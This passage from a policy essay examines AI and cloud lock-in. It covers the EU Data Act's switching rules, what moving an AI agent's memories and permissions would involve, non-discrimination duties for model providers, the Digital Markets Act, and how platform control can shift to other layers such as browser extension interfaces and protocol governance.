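This company would save €40,000 of €500,000, or 8%. TechRadar's *The EU is banning cloud switching fees* quotes the French provider OVHcloud, which calls proprietary formats, provider-specific services and staff trained on one system "anchors that the regulation doesn’t remove". OVHcloud would gain from stricter rules, but the obstacles it lists match the larger amounts in the table.

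The EU Data Act's first results concern data transfer fees. Computer Weekly's *EU Data Act prompts Google to scrap data transfer fees for UK multicloud users* reports that Google stopped charging departing customers for transfers in January 2024, the month the Act entered into force. Amazon and Microsoft followed in March. In September 2025 Google also made transfers free for European and British customers who use several clouds at once, while Microsoft began charging them at cost and Amazon offered lower rates on request. The timing suggests that the law influenced the companies well before it bound them. It is less clear whether more customers now switch. TechRound reports that Amazon told the British regulator that most of its customers already paid nothing for transfers, because the first 100 gigabytes each month are free. If so, abolishing the fees will not help many customers leave,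 although it may matter a lot to the few with enormous archives.

The Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its own position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026)). Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* explains that smaller providers of cloud software would escape most switching duties under contracts signed by 12 September 2025. So would providers of any size that had adapted most of a service to one customer, unless the service was basic infrastructure. The ban on switching charges would still apply to both groups. The amendments would also expressly allow proportionate penalties for leaving a fixed-term contract early.

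The American regulator did the opposite in 1993 and let customers leave their contracts when portability began. The Council's text also leaves open whether customers can end a fixed-term contract early or can only demand their data. If they can only demand their data, a provider could replace switching fees with longer contracts. None of this is final, because talks with the European Parliament could begin only once its members had agreed a position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

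### What an AI agent's user would have to move

Allison Stanger, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, wants people who switch AI providers to be able to take with them the conversations, corrections and adaptations that make an assistant useful to them, just as they can keep their phone number when they switch networks. European customers may already have part of this right. NORDIA Law's *What Does Cloud Switching Under The Data Act Require Of Providers Selling* (2026) says that AI sold as a cloud service will often fall under the Data Act, although the boundary is unsettled.

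Phone number portability is a good model for what agent portability should achieve, but it is little help in working out how to achieve it. A phone number is ten digits that mean the same thing on every network, whereas someone who has used an agent for two years would have to move several very different things.

| What the user has built up | What the move would take |
|---|---|
| Conversations, files and standing instructions | A complete export in a documented format |
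| Memories the provider has written about the user | A right that covers the provider's own inferences, and a new model that can use them |
| Training on the user's own examples | The examples, since the new model has to learn from them again |
| Access to email, banking and payroll | Fresh permission from the user and cooperation from each service |
| Limits on what the agent may do without asking | A test that the new agent interprets them in the same way |
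| Unfinished tasks and a record of past actions | Full logs, and a moment when one agent stops and the other starts |

Existing law is strongest on the first row. The Data Act covers data that customers put into a service or get out of it, but lets providers withhold trade secrets. A provider might therefore release every conversation but keep its summary of them. The user could ask the new agent to summarize the conversations itself, which might work well but would not reproduce what the old agent had learned to do.

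Users can move their connections to other services from one agent to another more easily if the agents share a standard. In late 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets a model use outside tools and data. A payroll company that supports the protocol does not have to build a separate connection for each model. A user who switches agents must still decide whether to trust the new one with the payroll.

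After an export, the old provider still has the user's data, whereas a phone number leaves the old network when it is transferred. The right to leave an AI provider should therefore include a right to have the original data erased. The Data Act's contract rules already include this right for exportable data.

An agency could test all this by rehearsing its exit. It could give a rival supplier's agent last month's tasks and the exported records, then see what goes wrong. NORDIA Law reports that public buyers in the Nordic countries increasingly want suppliers to show a credible way out before the buyers sign a contract. Buyers can easily ask for this at that stage.

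### Suppliers that compete with their customers

Portability does little to help customers if a supplier can shut out the alternatives. In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf from its Claude models after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. In a Brookings proposal, Ramzanali and Wheeler use this case to argue for a duty of non-discrimination. Model providers also sell their own applications, so they compete with companies that depend on them. The duty would bar providers from cutting off customers for competing with them, giving customers slower or lower-quality service, or using customers' data to copy their products. Ramzanali and Wheeler compare it with the duties that governments once placed on railway, telegraph and telephone companies.

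The rule would help users leave as well as help developers compete. Someone whose coding tool offers models from several suppliers can switch models by choosing from a menu, as long as those suppliers all keep serving the tool.

Equal prices may not be enough, though. Suppose a provider charges every application developer 8 per task for its model, which costs 2 to run. An application has other costs of 3 per task, and the provider sells its own application for 10. A rival that matches this price loses 1 on each task, while the provider earns 5. The provider can truthfully say that its own application division pays the same 8 as everyone else, but that 8 never leaves the company. Separating the two businesses would solve this, since an independent application company could not survive on a loss of 1 per task. But it could slow improvements that depend on one team building the model and the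 application together.

Hidden discrimination is hard to prove, but an auditor could look for it by sending the same tasks from different accounts. If a model succeeded on 80% of tasks for ordinary customers and 76% for a competitor, about 1,700 tasks from each account would give the auditor an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The rule would also need an exception for safety, because a provider must be able to cut off a customer who is building a weapon. Providers would be tempted to describe commercial reasons as safety reasons, but requiring a stated reason and a quick independent appeal would limit this.

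Europe already has a law of this type, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which forbids very large "gatekeeper" companies from favouring their own services. In June, the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should be designated under the law even though they do not meet its usual size thresholds (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). Together they have 55% of the European cloud market. In early December, TechRadar reported that a final decision was expected within weeks (*Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*). If designated, the companies would have six months to comply with duties on interoperability, lock-in and self-preferencing (The Business Times, *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny under EU's tech rules*).

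These duties would apply to the cloud services on which many businesses run AI. But Ramzanali and Wheeler note that the Commission has decided not to extend the DMA to generative AI services themselves, so it would not have protected Windsurf. Britain has also concentrated on the cloud. In July 2025 an inquiry group at the Competition and Markets Authority found that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year. It recommended investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft should have "strategic market status", which would let the authority write conduct rules for each company. These rules, too, would affect AI mainly through the cloud services it runs on.

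Rules that make it easier to leave a cloud provider also do little about how providers attract customers. Tyagi (2026), in *Can Europe’s Digital Markets Act and Data Act Rein in Cloud Hyperscalers?*, points out that the big providers give new customers free credits and charge little or nothing for bringing data in. A start-up may build everything around one provider before it has paid a bill. Theory predicts these early discounts wherever switching costs are high, and many start-ups would be sorry to lose them.

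### Paying for an alternative

If no adequate alternative exists, a government or charity can fund one. Stanger proposes a network of small AI systems run by public libraries and similar institutions. A county historical society, for instance, might have a system that uses its old deeds and newspapers to answer questions and cites the box where each source is kept. The system's charter would expire after three years unless the society's board renewed it.

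Stanger estimates that a first network of 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 to $1.5 billion over three years, or about $10 million for each institution, which only a donor or a national government could easily provide. The full version would cost $50 to $75 billion over five years. She compares this with the roughly $700 billion the largest cloud companies are expected to spend on infrastructure this year, but that shows only that the country can afford it. Libraries would be good at local history and at earning their readers' trust, but a business that wanted to replace its coding agent would need something much closer to the best commercial models.

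The EU is considering a more industrial approach. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act aims to triple Europe's data centre capacity in five to seven years, and a draft report for the European Parliament recommends using public purchasing to help European providers grow (Matheson, *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act*, 2026). The draft report also warns of "sovereignty washing", in which providers get an independence label they have not earned.

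Even an alternative with few customers can restrain the market leader, because buyers who could switch to it can ask for a better price. But public money spent on an alternative makes leaving easier only if the new service accepts data from the old one and lets customers leave in turn. A ministry that moved from an American cloud to a European one with its own proprietary formats would become dependent on the new supplier instead.

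### Control can move to another layer

Rules usually apply to a particular product or connection, so a company may be able to regain control elsewhere. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) examines this in the history of four technologies meant to act for their users, including ad blockers and spam filters.

Early ad blockers relied on public lists of advertising addresses that volunteers maintained. The lists were highly portable, since anyone who disagreed with a decision could copy a list and change it. In 2019 Google, which sells more of the advertising these lists block than any other company, announced a redesign of the interface that its Chrome browser offers to extensions. Under the old interface, an ad blocker could inspect and stop each request as it happened. Under the new one, it has to submit its rules in advance, and Chrome limits how many it may use. Google did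 not ban any ad blockers or lists, but Chrome can no longer run the lists in full.

Google said the change would improve security and speed, and the old arrangement did have faults. Malicious extensions could use the same powers as ad blockers, and about 90% of the blocking rules in the main list went unused in ordinary browsing. Developers disagree about how much blocking power the change removed. Ad blocking clearly shows control moving to another layer, but the lock-in is mild because users who object can install Firefox, which kept the old interface.

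Spam filtering is more worrying, because email is one of the most open systems ever built. In the 1990s, volunteers published lists of computers that sent spam. Their criteria were fairly clear, and listed senders could dispute their listing in public. As criminals began to send spam from large networks of hijacked computers, the big email companies turned to machine-learning filters trained on their customers' mail. Much less spam now reaches inboxes, but a few companies decide whether anyone's email arrives, and a small organisation whose messages disappear usually cannot find out why. The main industry forum on the subject admits only members and does not publish its proceedings.

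Gamba and colleagues accept that the winning filters succeeded partly because they worked better, and do not claim that improving them required excluding outsiders. They chose their four cases to cover a range of outcomes, so the study cannot show how often control moves this way. It does show that an interoperability rule can remain fully in force while no longer serving most of its purpose.

They see an early version of the same pattern in the Model Context Protocol. Major AI providers adopted it within a year, and Anthropic has since given it to a foundation whose governing board consists of platform companies. Organisations that represent users have no formal standing in the foundation. The protocol currently makes it easier to switch models, and its specifications are still new enough to change. But if the board later decided to prevent agents from, for example, comparing prices across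 shops, users could face the same restriction whichever provider they chose.

Gamba and colleagues recommend institutions in which outsiders can formally challenge such decisions, as they can in American financial regulation through public comment periods and judicial review. This lets critics be heard but doesn't guarantee that they win. The US financial regulator proposed new conflict-of-interest rules for automated investment advice, then withdrew them in 2025 after the industry objected. A regulator could also write duties in terms of what users must be able to do, so that a company that removes one way of doing it has to provide another. The Data Act's general duty to remove obstacles to switching comes close to this, but courts will have to decide how far it reaches.

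### Standards, small firms and security

A compulsory standard can also preserve a poor design. If a regulator had fixed a format for AI records in 2023, it would probably have described a list of chat messages, with no place for an agent's permissions or unfinished tasks. Every provider would then have had to support the old format while building what customers needed alongside it. The regulator would have been David's "blind giant", choosing when it knew least. Since AI can translate between formats, a law can now require only that exports be complete and well documented, and leave the format to the companies.

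Compliance is also easier for large firms. An export system that costs €500,000 to build takes 0.05% of yearly revenue at a company with sales of €1 billion, but 10% at one with sales of €5 million. A portability law could therefore weaken the small rivals that customers were supposed to move to. The Council's exemption for smaller providers' older contracts addresses this, but leaves those providers' customers with fewer rights. That trade-off seems reasonable while the contracts run out, but a permanent exemption would let every small provider build its business on locking customers in.

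Thieves can also exploit open connections. In 2019 the security researcher James Pavur used the GDPR's right of access to request his fiancée's data from companies, with her consent but without proving that he was acting for her. About a quarter of the companies that held data on her handed it over. A stolen export from an AI agent could do far more damage, since it might contain years of private conversations and a list of connected accounts. Strict identity checks and a short delay before each export would reduce the danger, but they would also give a reluctant provider an excuse to stall. The law should therefore set a minimum standard for identity checks and limit how long a provider can delay an export.

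### Nobody can switch governments

Stanger writes that being able to leave is what makes a person a citizen rather than a subject. That works as a slogan for an AI company's customers, but it describes states poorly. Most people cannot easily leave their country, and they are citizens because they can vote, go to court and protest there.

In the benefits office, portability would help parliament replace the supplier of the AI agents. It would not help a claimant whom the agents have wrongly refused, because there is no competing ministry to take the claim to. The claimant needs reasons for the decision, an appeal to someone who can change it, and a vote. Markets cannot supply these, and a government that used AI to make itself independent of its people could withdraw them along with the right to data portability.

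Portable records of qualifications, pensions and medical history would make emigration easier, but people would still need their own country to let them leave and another to admit them. About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, and its government responded by building the Berlin Wall.
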